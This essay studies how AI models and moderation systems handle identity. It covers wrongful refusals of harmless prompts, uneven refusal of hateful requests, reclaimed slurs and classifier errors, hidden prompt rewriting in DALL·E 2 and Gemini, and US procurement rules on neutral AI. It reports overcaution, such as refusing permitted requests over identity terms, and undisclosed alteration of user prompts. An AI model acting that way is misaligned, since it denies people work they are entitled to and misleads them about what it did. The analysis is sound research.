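On encyclopedia text, the problem has almost disappeared from the newer and larger models. It persists on ToxiGen, but many of the prompts there are statements that don't ask for anything, which may explain some of the refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that refusal behavior is stable within a model family. The Llama figures don't support this very well, because the refusal rate on ToxiGen more than doubled from Llama 2 to Llama 3 and later fell to 2%. The last Llama model is about nine times the size of the others, so it is unclear whether size or better training caused the drop.

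A model may also refuse a request because of the identity the user states rather than the subject of the request. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports 706 BOLD prompts that a model completed for users who stated one identity and refused for users who stated another. One prompt was the beginning of a sentence about collectivist anarchism, which has nothing to do with the user. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since models don't always answer the same question the same way, but the paper concludes that the refusals fell disproportionately on certain identities.

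Refusals can also depend on how a prompt is worded. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) includes tests that asked how a person from a given group would judge the relationship between two sentences. Qwen1.5-32B refused 0.44% of the open-ended versions, but none when the prompt told it to answer only with a label. A user who gets a refusal might therefore succeed by rephrasing, if they realise that the identity term was the problem.

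None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026. The trend in the table suggests that those models may rarely refuse harmless requests about identity, but that is a guess until someone measures it.

Models also refuse hateful requests unevenly across groups. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B 800 requests for demeaning text, repeating each with only the group changed, for a total of 32,800 prompts. Across the models, refusals were most common for requests about transgender, Jewish and Mexican people, and least common for those about men, women, Taoists, Americans, Canadians and the French. For GPT-4o, the differences by gender were too small to rule out chance.

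In these cases the refusal protects the group, so the people harmed are those the model is willing to insult. Making the model less sensitive to the word "Jewish" might fix the refusals of harmless prompts but also weaken this protection. Making it more sensitive to every group's name would strengthen the protection but lead to more refusals of harmless prompts. The better remedy is to train the model to recognise what the user is asking for, which is the same for every group in Khorramrouz and Levy's prompts.

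There is some evidence that a model can make fewer wrongful refusals without giving more harmful answers. Across the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate of wrongful refusals had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful answers (r = −0.03). On a test of borderline requests, Airavata, a model developed for India, refused 40.7% of the harmless ones and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the dangerous ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size, refused 0.8% of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the dangerous ones. Tightening a particular filter usually blocks some acceptable text, as OpenAI's image tests showed, but a company with a poorly trained model can reduce both errors at once.

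## Reclaimed slurs and disagreement within groups

Better training can reduce both kinds of error only if people agree on what an error is. Almost everyone would agree that a classifier shouldn't flag "I am a gay man", but people agree much less about reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group now use for themselves.

### "Queer" and the n-word

At New York's Pride march in 1990, activists handed out a flyer explaining why they called themselves queer. They described the word as "a sly and ironic weapon we can steal from the homophobe's hands", though they had nothing against "gay". The flyer marked the founding of Queer Nation, whose members chanted "queer" in the street. Popa-Wyatt, in *Reclamation* (2020), considers this attempt to reclaim the word more successful than most, although some LGBT people still reject it because of its history.

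Black Americans had long used the n-word among themselves, but some of their first recorded public uses of it came after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, from comedians such as Dick Gregory and Richard Pryor. Black people use the reclaimed form, often spelled with a final "a", mostly to express friendship with each other, without inviting anyone else to say it. The philosopher Robin Jeshion calls this "insular reclamation" and distinguishes it from "pride reclamation", such as the public use of "queer".

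A reclaimed slur can keep its old meaning alongside the new one. A stranger can shout "queer" from a car, and the man he shouted at can repeat the word when he tells a friend about it that evening, then go to a queer film club at the weekend. A blocklist treats all three uses the same way.

Popa-Wyatt explains the difference by what the speaker does with the word. Someone who uses a slur assigns the target a low position in the conversation and takes a high one. This works only if the two people fit those roles, and a gay man who calls his friend queer doesn't fit the role of oppressor, so the insult fails. If enough people use the word this way, listeners learn a second convention in which it expresses pride or friendship. Because the new meaning spreads through repetition, a platform that deletes every use of the word removes insults but also holds back this change.

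Popa-Wyatt also models the contest as a simple game. The first number in each cell is the bigot's gain or loss of power, and the second is the target's.

| | Target uses the word proudly | Target doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Bigot uses it as an insult | (−1, +1) or (0, 0) | (+1, −1) |
| Bigot doesn't use it | (−1, +1) | (0, 0) |

In Popa-Wyatt's game, the target does better by using the word, whatever the bigot does. But Popa-Wyatt assumed these rewards rather than measuring them, and treated the whole group as one player. A gay man who remembers a beating whenever he hears the word may lose something each time another gay man uses it. The philosopher Lynne Tirrell calls people who think a slur can never lose its insult "absolutists", and some of them belong to the groups that the slurs target.

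Philosophers also disagree about who can reclaim a slur. Popa-Wyatt argues that outsiders lack the standing to start the process, though close friends may sometimes join in later, and that even friendly attempts can backfire because they recall the oppressor's role. Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022) present evidence in *Who Reclaims Slurs?* that outsiders have reclaimed slurs in special circumstances, and conclude that the rule that only group members can do so is only approximately true. If they are right, a filter that blocked a slur unless a group member wrote it would wrongly block some reclaimed uses, even if it always identified the author correctly. It would also let through slurs that members use to insult each other.

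### Posts by gender-queer authors

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested whether software can recognise reclaimed slurs. They use "gender-queer" for transgender and non-binary people. They collected tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, choosing tweets that contained a slur probably not used as an insult and that a classifier called Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled each blank with eight words in turn, including "queer", "dyke" and harsher terms for transgender people, to create a dataset called QueerReclaimLex.

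Six gender-queer annotators judged the sentences, with two assigned to each. They considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author was an outsider. Part of this gap came from the definition of harm they used, since most of its criteria, such as using a slur pejoratively, applied only to outsiders.

The researchers then tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). When a group member had written the post, at least six in ten of each system's flags were wrong (a precision of 0.4 or less). Telling the language models that the author was a group member helped only a little.

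The published figures suggest that LLaMA 2, without information about the author, flagged roughly 70% of harmless posts by group members. It caught 90% of the harmful posts, but only 19% of its flags were right. In a set of 1,000 posts, 155 of them harmful, it would catch about 140 harmful posts and flag about 735 posts in total, including 595 of the 845 harmless ones. When the researchers told the model that the author was a group member and added four worked examples with explanations, the estimated share of harmless posts flagged fell to 21%, but the share of harmful posts caught also fell, to 78%.

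Some of the sentences make the author's membership clear, for example by saying "some of us". On these 464 sentences no model had an F1 score above 0.24. F1 combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of harmful posts that the model catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Cohen (2024) reported in the university news article *Flagged for Being Queer* that models were in some cases "right less than 24% of the time". That figure is an F1 score, not the share of correct answers, and F1 tends to be low when few of the sentences are harmful. The published recall figures are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 of the 464 sentences were harmful. If so, Mistral scored 0.24 by catching five of them and wrongly flagging about 21 of the other 449, or 5%. GPT-3.5 is a better example of the problem, since without help it wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the harmless sentences.

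Detoxify and Perspective, which receive only the text, also missed more than half of the sentences that the annotators considered harmful when written by an outsider. A single score for such a sentence can't be right for both group members and outsiders. The rate of wrongful flags would probably be lower in everyday use, because every template came from a tweet that a classifier had already mislabeled.

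### Members who disagree with one another

A company that asks group members about a reclaimed slur may not get a consistent answer. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement than Dorn and colleagues, whose annotators gave the same answer about group members' posts 83% of the time. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues recruited 21 people through organisations for Black people, queer people and women in AI. Each person judged 100 posts containing a slur for their own community: the n-word, the f-word (for gay men) or the b-word (for women).

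To measure agreement, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| If a group member wrote it, is it pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
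| If a group member wrote it, should a system report it as hate speech? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| If an outsider wrote it, should a system report it? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Alpha can be low even when people mostly agree. If six people each picked 95% of posts at random to report, any two would agree on about 90% of posts, yet alpha would be close to zero. So the annotators may broadly agree that outsiders shouldn't use the n-word, despite the alpha of −0.06. Such agreement is less likely on the question about reclamation, where all the annotators gave the same answer for only 3–7% of posts, and that answer was almost always "neither".

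Annotators disagreed partly about what a post meant. One took a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a definition of harm to apply, whereas Chance and colleagues asked people what they personally would want a system to report.

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest that more context wouldn't resolve every disagreement. One transgender participant didn't reclaim the f-word and thought of it as belonging to cisgender gay men. To that person, a gay man who uses the word is both an outsider and a member, in different senses. Participants who had grown up outside the United States had met the b-word mainly as an attack on women. Chance and colleagues don't claim that the participants, who all had connections to AI research, represent their communities, and a broader sample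 might well disagree more.

Chance and colleagues also compared the share of annotators who would report each post with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. If half would report a post and Perspective gave it 0.9, the gap was 0.4. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. Perspective thus scored all these posts much as if outsiders had written them, and never below 0.40. It was closest to the annotators on the b-word, with gaps of 0.18 and 0.22. It also wrongly gave a high score to a post that used the British slang word for cigarettes to describe smoking 20 at once.

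### Moderation by written policy

Newer moderation systems are language models that follow a written policy, and in principle a policy can mention reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four such systems, four general-purpose models and Perspective on the same 300 posts.

The policies differ in what they ban and how much they reveal.

| System | What outsiders can see of its policy | Result on reclaimed slurs |
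|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Bans content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" | Often flagged them as hate |
| ShieldGemma | Bans racial slurs but allows positive references to a group | Flagged too many until the policy changed |
| OpenAI's moderation model | Lists its categories, but customers must choose a threshold | Often gave them high scores for hate or harassment |
| WildGuard | Lists harms, but answers only whether a text is harmful | Flagged all of them |

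Llama Guard's errors are the most informative, because a friendly use of a reclaimed word doesn't demean anyone and so doesn't break the policy as written. WildGuard's errors are less surprising, because it is designed to check requests to a chatbot, not social media posts.

The systems' agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Nearly every system scored below zero on the n-word. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the models' instructions.

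Those definitions also helped Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. The models repeated the new wording in their explanations whichever answer they gave. For example, "reclamatory" became the most distinctive term in their reasons for calling a use of the n-word derogatory.

For ShieldGemma, the researchers added a sentence stating that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. The average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to general leniency rather than better judgment. That seems slightly harsh, since the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, but some real insults would also get through.

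The test has two weaknesses that make the models look worse. The annotators assumed that a group member wrote each post, but the models received this information only with the longer instructions. Some of the improvement may have come from that assumption rather than from the definitions. The correct answers were also majority votes on the question where alpha was between 0.05 and 0.18, and a model can't closely match annotators who differ this much. Chance and Chang acknowledge this second problem.

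A policy that works for one community may fail for another. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a system entered in a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. According to the paper, reclamation varies by language and culture, and the system uses a separate threshold for each language.

### Four ways to settle the disagreement

A company that asks a community what to do about a reclaimed slur will get several answers, and how it combines them can matter more than the answers themselves. Suppose each of six members independently objects to 20% of posts. If the company blocks a post only when at least four members object, it will block about 2% of posts. If any one member can veto a post, it will block 74%, and with twenty members that rises to 99%. Real opinions overlap more than this, but agreement scores (alphas) of 0.17 to 0.20 are not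 far from independence.

Majority rule is easy to explain and check, but it works badly when the people who lose the vote are a smaller group within the group. For example, gay men could outvote transgender people on the f-slur, though both have had it shouted at them. Someone also has to decide who gets a vote, and researchers often recruit through professional networks, which leaves out most of the people concerned.

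Letting any panel member veto a use of a word protects whoever is hurt most, which is a strong argument for a veto when the word recalls violence. But on any large panel someone will object to almost every use, so the veto works like a blocklist and would have blocked Queer Nation's flyer.

Letting each user choose what to hide avoids the need for one answer for everyone. A person who never wants to see the n-word can hide it without deleting it for anyone else. But a simple switch hides friendly uses along with insults. Chance and colleagues cite a participant in an earlier study who called an "n-word" switch problematic for African Americans for this reason. User settings also leave people to protect themselves from abuse. And if most users keep a strict default, a Black author's posts that use the word will reach few readers, whatever setting the author chooses.

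A rule based on the speaker's identity comes closest to how most people judge these words in conversation. Dorn and colleagues' annotators would have allowed most of the sentences from a group member and few from an outsider. On a platform, though, the rule requires the company to know who is gay, transgender or Black. It could ask, but a gay teenager might then have to come out to a company before using the word "queer" in a joke. A record of users' identities would be dangerous in a country that punishes homosexuality, and elsewhere people could lose their jobs or families if it leaked. The company could instead infer identity from someone's posts and contacts. Chance and colleagues reject this as surveillance, and a wrong guess would penalise people without explanation.

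Asking people also invites impersonation. A troll can easily tick a box or begin a post with "as a gay man". Checking would require evidence, and no document proves that someone is bisexual. Even a rule that identified everyone correctly would be hard to apply to chatbots, which belong to no group. The rule might prevent a chatbot from calling anyone queer, but it wouldn't settle whether the chatbot may quote the flyer or help a lesbian user write a speech about the word "dyke".

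Chance and Chang suggest sending cases that depend on the speaker to human reviewers and involving communities in writing the policy. Reviewers can look at the rest of a conversation, which would spare many harmless posts. They would still need to know what to do when community members disagree.

### Letting users exempt a word

Personal settings are easier to defend in a private chat, where usually only the person who chooses to see a word will see it. Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, built a filter with such settings at Google DeepMind. It compares Perspective's toxicity score, H, with two thresholds.

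| Score | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| H below 0.35 | Shows the chatbot's answer |
| H from 0.35 to just under 0.7 | Names the phrase that caused the score and asks whether the user wants to see the answer |
| H of 0.7 or more | Blocks the answer |

A user who chooses to see an answer then decides whether the filter should block similar text in future, let it through or ask again. The filter scores phrases of two or three words, so a user can exempt one phrase without switching off the filter. The company still controls the upper threshold, for material it won't show to anyone.

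Thirty volunteers from Google DeepMind tried this filter and an ordinary one with a single threshold of 0.35, in random order. They talked to a chatbot about identity for up to ten minutes with each filter. The researchers excluded three people who failed an attention check.

Whenever the new filter offered to show an answer, the participants accepted. In 68.3% of the follow-up choices they let similar text through in future, in 14.5% they didn't, and in the rest they put off the decision. The new filter triggered an average of 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 for the ordinary one. The average rating on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100 rose from 58.9 to 66.8, with an estimated gain between 2.6 and 13.8 points.

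However, participants felt less able to change the chatbot's answers with the new filter than with the old one. Chien and colleagues suggest that the choices raised expectations that the system didn't meet. This is plausible, because the filter let people see an answer but not improve it. Some participants had also changed the subject to avoid the filter. One wrote that they talked about class instead because questions about race and LGBT rights mostly got the reply "I don't know".

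The study shows that people will use such a control, but it provides little evidence about whether the control helps people who reclaim slurs. The researchers asked no demographic questions. The participants came from internal groups interested in responsible AI, so they probably had more patience with a filter's questions than most people would. The researchers also set the thresholds low so that the filter would trigger often enough to test.

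The design is also limited because users never get the choice if Perspective scores a friendly use of a slur above 0.7. Raising the upper threshold would help, but it would also expose users to worse material. An exemption also covers hostile uses of the same phrase, though a user who finds that unpleasant could remove the exemption.

Such a filter avoids asking users who they are, but some privacy risk remains. A saved list that exempts phrases containing "dyke" and "queer" is a fair clue to the user's sexuality. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the list on the user's device or deleting it when the conversation ends, but deleting it would mean the user has to answer the same questions in each new conversation.

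## Rewritten prompts in image generators and the US rule on neutral AI

Image generators have often rewritten users' prompts without telling them, unlike a filter that asks the user before hiding an answer. This rewriting can add or remove identity terms, and companies have used it to bring missing groups back into pictures. Google's attempt to make pictures more diverse went badly wrong in 2024, and the US government now has rules against buying AI that alters its answers for ideological reasons.

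### Adding people to a request

Suppose a user asks for a picture of "a doctor". Rewriting software checks whether the request involves a person and whether it already gives a race or gender. If it doesn't, the software picks attributes, at random or in set proportions, and adds them to the prompt. The image model receives "a South Asian woman doctor", but the user isn't shown the added words.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of women the model draws when nobody mentions gender, r the share of requests that the rewriter changes, and q the share of those to which it adds "woman". If the model follows its instructions,

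share of women = r × q + (1 − r) × p

If a model drew women in 5% of its pictures of doctors, and a rewriter changed 80% of requests and added "woman" to half of those, the share of women would rise to 41%. The company doesn't have to retrain the model to get this result, but the model still associates doctors with men. It will draw men for nearly all the requests that the rewriter leaves alone, and may still make every nurse in the background a woman.

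OpenAI announced a change of this sort to its image generator DALL·E 2 in July 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt for a person, such as "firefighter", doesn't specify race or gender. In an internal test, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI gave no percentages, but at most about 8% of users could have said this before, because twelve times that share can't exceed 100%.

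OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked. According to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, some pictures contained text that nobody had requested, apparently because the system had added words to the prompts. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that coherent text was rare in generated images unless it was in the prompt. For example, if software adds "woman" to a prompt for a person holding a sign, the image model may write the word on the sign. OpenAI was more open about the rewriting in DALL·E 3.

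The stated aim in 2022 was to reflect "the diversity of the world's population". About a quarter of the world's people live in South Asia, so by that standard roughly one in eight of the doctors pictured should be a South Asian woman. A user in Norway might expect far fewer, and a user in Delhi far more. Someone has to choose which population the images should reflect, and a hidden rewriter applies that choice to every user.

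### A filter that removed women

An earlier safety measure accounted for some of the missing women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed sexual and violent images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures used to train the model. Its staff trained classifiers to find such images and set them to catch nearly all of them, even if that meant wrongly flagging many others. They reasoned that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break the company's content policy.

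To test the effect of filtering the training pictures, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one on the filtered pictures and one on all of them. When prompted with "a ceo", the version trained on all the pictures drew more men than women, while the version trained on the filtered ones drew almost only men.

The engineers then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, there would now be about 91 mentions of "woman" for every 100 of "man". That change seems too small to explain why women chief executives nearly vanished, so the losses may have been much heavier in some kinds of picture, or the model may have amplified the imbalance. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in more sexualised contexts, and that its classifiers might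 also have been biased.

The repair gave more weight to surviving pictures that resembled the removed ones. A further classifier estimated the chance that an image came from the unfiltered dataset and not the filtered one, and the engineers calculated

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the model learns from it as if it had appeared four times. These weights brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" each to within about 1% of their original values.

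Weighting can't recover the pictures that the filters removed, though. It only makes the remaining pictures of women appear more often in training. It also restores only the balance of the original data, in which most chief executives were already men. Restoring that balance was OpenAI's only aim at this stage. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the filters, which gave the model more pictures to learn from and reduced its bias against generating women.

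A news article reposted by the AI Incident Database called the loss of women from DALL·E 2's pictures "erasure". The word fits, although nobody intended the result. The filter was partly meant to protect women from sexualised images, but it also removed many harmless images of women.

### Gemini's historical pictures

Google had the opposite problem in February 2024, when its chatbot Gemini began to generate pictures of people. Users soon shared images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). They also complained that Gemini seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the pictures as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". On February 22, about three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures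 of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive who had defended Gmail's ban on gendered pronouns as the only reliable technique, gave Google's explanation the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had wanted the feature to work for users all over the world. He said that someone who asks for football players probably wants to see more than one ethnicity, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

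He named two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people in its pictures but hadn't accounted for requests where variety would plainly be wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and treated some harmless requests as sensitive.

Raghavan's word "tuning" could mean that Google added words to prompts, trained the model further, or did both. A rewriter that checks only the wording of a request would probably produce the first fault.

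| Request | Race or gender in the wording? | Does the setting limit who should appear? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A doctor" | No | No | Vary the people |
| "A white veterinarian with a dog" | Race | No | Follow the stated race |
| "A US senator in 1800" | No | Yes, to white men | Show a white man |
| "A US senator in 1800, reimagined as a Black woman" | Yes | The user has set history aside | Follow the request |

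A rewriter that looks for identity terms handles the second and fourth requests correctly but treats the senator like the doctor. To handle the senator correctly, it needs historical information and a way to detect that the user wants a historical picture rather than one of people in costume.

Raghavan's second cause doesn't explain why Gemini appeared to be cautious about requests for white people. One guess is that the model associated requests about "white" people with racist propaganda, much as other systems associate "gay" with abuse. Anthropic's moderation prompt had a similar problem with terms for white people in Proebsting and colleagues' test sentences. Raghavan published no figures on how often either fault occurred.

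Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024) that the results were "completely unacceptable". He promised new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing by people who try to provoke failures. The pause was also a blunt intervention, since for a time Gemini generated no images of people from any group.

### Whom did Gemini erase?

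Refusing to draw a white family is a clear case of erasure, because the group doesn't appear even when a user asks for it. It resembles how Google brought up a blank for "bisexual" while similar words worked.

The historical pictures are harder to classify. They left white people out of scenes in which nearly everyone was white, and a child who learned history from them would learn something false. But they may have hidden more about other groups. The men who founded the United States were white because law and custom kept everyone else out of power. A picture that puts a Black woman among them hides that exclusion. Pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms likewise hide the regime's persecution of Black people.

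By Liu and colleagues' definition, erasure depends on whether an output reproduces an undesirable background condition. The habit of leaving racism out of national history is an obvious candidate for such a condition, but it is much harder to point to a long habit of leaving white people out of pictures of the Founding Fathers.

On Engelmann and Susser's account, it matters that white people are the dominant group in the United States, because the harm lies in keeping people from dealing with one another as peers. Three weeks of refusals by one product probably did little to the standing of white people, whom films and advertisements show constantly. The same refusals could have done much more harm to a small group that is rarely pictured anywhere.

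Social position therefore affects how serious the harm is, but it doesn't make the refusals acceptable. A user who asked for a white family and got a lecture was treated worse than a user who asked for a Black family. A company also can't easily base a rule on social position, because it sells the same product in countries where white people are a small minority. Fixing an unequal refusal doesn't subordinate anyone, so Engelmann and Susser's exception for white supremacists' complaints doesn't apply.

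### How transgender and non-binary people want to appear

Some groups risk more harm from being drawn badly than from being left out, so blocking a request can seem to protect them. Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, examined this for people who aren't cisgender. They put gender terms into ten templates, such as "[person] at a corporate event", to make 231 prompts for DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Six annotators labelled 984 of the resulting images.

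About 12% of the images for trans identities and 14% of those for two-spirit people contained nudity. Two-spirit is an identity among some Indigenous peoples of North America. The two-spirit images were also the least realistic and often showed people in an approximation of traditional dress. About 28% of the images for non-binary people contained text or symbols, and 18% of those for queer people contained a flag.

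The safety filters did not solve this problem and made it worse. Stable Diffusion replaced images it judged sexual with a black square, most often for prompts containing "transgender", including one for a transgender man at a corporate event. It still produced several pornographic images. DALL·E 2 refused some requests for a smiling trans or transgender person stroking a dog, probably because of the word "stroking", but accepted the same request for a man or a woman. It also refused some versions with "cisgender", which suggests that the filter reacted to explicit gender vocabulary and not only to mentions of transgender people.

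The researchers next asked 35 people who weren't cisgender to rate seven ways of handling such requests. Several amount to rewriting the prompt to remove an identity term rather than add one, so that "a trans woman at a corporate event" becomes "a woman at a corporate event".

| Proposal | Response |
|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | Fairly unsatisfactory, though some preferred it |
| Ignore terms such as "trans", with or without a notice or a symbol such as a flag in the picture | Deeply unpopular |
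| Ignore all gender terms | Deeply unpopular |
| Warn that the picture might be offensive | Unpopular on average, but a minority found it fairly acceptable |
| Train the model on more images of non-cisgender people | Most satisfactory by far |

Adding a flag would also have turned a stereotype from the image test into a rule. In interviews with four of the respondents, interviewees objected that warning labels could make the community seem offensive and that ignoring identity terms would erase it.

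Ungless and colleagues didn't ask respondents about blocking a request outright. They infer that respondents would have rejected it, because respondents so often mentioned the harm of not being represented. That is probably right for this group, but people who fear violence or ridicule might accept a refusal in place of a pornographic picture. The study should have asked about this directly, especially as no transgender women took part in the interviews. All 35 respondents had some familiarity with AI, and 30 were white.

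Even the most popular remedy worried some respondents, who thought a labelled collection of pictures of transgender people could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The researchers saw the same risk in their own images and released them only on request. Respondents also wanted to adjust pictures themselves, which would let someone correct a beard or a flag, but it would also help anyone who wanted to make a degrading picture.

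### When treating groups differently is accurate

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) traces Gemini's error to a wider assumption that fair software treats all groups alike, though the error can look like excessive concern for minorities. The paper's other examples include Claude answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini recommending the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play China's last emperor.

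A review of 37 tests of fairness in language models found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. Such tests typically swap one group's name for another and count any change in the answer as bias. This works well for "I am a [term] person", where the answer shouldn't change. But if the test varied the group instead of the setting, it would penalise a model for drawing different people as senators in 1800 and as nurses today.

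Wang, Phan and colleagues sort questions into three kinds by what could make an answer correct. A descriptive question has a factual answer. For example, a shop that bans headwear can generally forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap, but US law may require it to accommodate a hijab. A normative question depends on values, such as whether calling a Muslim a terrorist is more harmful than calling an atheist one. The third kind leaves open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. The image prompt "a doctor" is of this kind, because facts alone can't determine which picture is correct.

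They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions of the first two kinds. In half of them the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Two scores measure the result:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

A is the number of times the model correctly picks a group. B and C count its errors on the same questions, either picking the wrong group or answering that there is no difference. D and E count the times it picks one group or the other when it should treat them alike. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 cases where there is a difference, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 cases where there isn't. Its DiffAware score is 0.6 and its CtxtAware score is 600 / 800, or 0.75. Random guessing would score about a third on both.

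GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these newer tests. More capable models were better at telling when a difference between groups mattered, but no better at recognising the differences.

The researchers tried four prompts that told models to avoid bias, and the DiffAware score fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now said that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences instead led them to report differences that did not exist.

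The scores come from 2024 text models and questions that mostly reflected American law and values, so they are weak evidence about current image generators, but the distinction still applies. A system that diversifies the 1800 senator makes a factual error. For "a doctor", Wang and colleagues favour offering several versions and letting the user choose, as Google Translate did with "o bir doktor". An image generator could do this more easily than Gmail could, since people often ask for several pictures at once.

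People will always disagree about the normative questions. In one set, the model is asked whether there should be a greater effort to increase the share of Black or white Americans in an occupation, and "Black Americans" is scored as correct where they are underrepresented. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may hold other values and should choose their tests accordingly. The administration that took office in January 2025 saw this kind of answer as what was wrong with AI.

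### The US order of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. It doesn't name any company, but the first example clearly matches Gemini.

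Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

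Under the order, DEI in AI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

A hidden rewriter that turns "a doctor" into "a South Asian woman doctor" fits the second item closely. Showing the user the rewritten prompt might bring it within the exception for judgments that users can readily see, although that exception would not excuse a false picture of 1800. OpenAI's filter unintentionally reduced the number of women in DALL·E 2's data, so that bias would probably not count as an ideological judgment. The weighting that corrected it was deliberate, and a hostile official could call that manipulation of sexual representation, in which case the correction would violate the order even though the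 original bias probably would not.

The US rule's leading examples are pictures, but its binding requirements cover language models, which it defines by their ability to answer in natural language. The rule also states that it is not meant as a general regulation of what private companies sell to the public.

### What suppliers must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) gives the details. It repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update purchasing policies, and must give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. They should apply the guidance to image and voice tools "where practicable". The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

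Every supplier of a language model must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, instructions for users, and a channel for complaints about biased answers. An agency may ask for more if the intended use calls for it:

| Subject | What the agency may ask about |
|---|---|
| Instructions | System prompts, which tell the model how to answer, especially when facts are uncertain or disputed |
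| Filters | The types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict |
| Tests | Results and methods of bias tests, including pairs of prompts on political topics |
| Resellers | Any filters, prompts or training that a company added to someone else's model |
| Foreign rules | Changes made to comply with another government's regulations |

The answers would reveal much of what outsiders have had to guess about Copilot, Zo and Gemini, but they go to the agency, and the guidance doesn't require anyone to publish them. Under the guidance, agencies should also avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, where practicable. Under the order itself, one way suppliers can be open about ideological judgments is to disclose their specifications, the written rules for how a model should behave.

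The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how an agency can write the US rule on neutral AI into a contract. By default, a model must not favour any party, ideology or viewpoint, though a user can ask for a particular perspective. The supplier must test for demographic and ideological bias and correct systematic bias at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

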